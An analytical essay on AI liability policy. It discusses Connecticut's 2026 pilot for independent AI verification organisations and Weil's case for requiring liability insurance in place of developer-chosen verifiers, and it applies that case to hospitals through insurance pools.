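The Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, passed in 2026, sets up an inspection pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations. They would check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026). Certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it, as Weil explains in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). A federal bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. A Californian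 bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability failed this session.

Weil objects that the companies would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities shopped for the credit-rating agency that would rate them most generously, and verifiers would face the same pressure to be lenient. The government could withdraw the licences of lenient verifiers, but identifying them would require much of the expertise that it had hoped verifiers would supply. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the mistake. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent.

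This is a strong argument against relying on certificates alone, and it also applies to a hospital that picks its own inspector. A certificate also provides no compensation to injured patients, and if it makes a certified hospital harder to sue, some of them will receive less.

Weil seems too confident that competition makes insurers price accurately, since some American malpractice insurance appears to have been underpriced in the 1990s. Weil accepts that an insurer has little reason to price the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it, and would keep public oversight of such risks.

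A more immediate problem with compulsory commercial insurance for deployers is that insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. If the law required only a general liability policy, a hospital could comply and still have no cover for AI. The law would have to specify what the policy must include and provide for deployers that no insurer would cover at the price of such a policy. England used an assigned risks pool for solicitors in that position, and the pool became expensive.

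A member-owned pool has some of an insurer's incentive to inspect strictly, since lenient inspections cost its members money. Its weakness is that the members also elect the people who set the standards. A pool could combine the approaches by choosing and paying an independent verifier itself, so that no hospital could choose a lenient one, and by buying commercial reinsurance, so that someone outside the membership would also lose money if the checks were poor.

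Connecticut's law requires an evaluation of its pilot, with recommendations, but certificates alone will not show whether certified organisations harm fewer people. A hospital pool that knew its members' claims and the number of letters their systems wrote could compare certified members with the rest. Careful hospitals would probably be the first to seek a certificate, though, which could bias the comparison.
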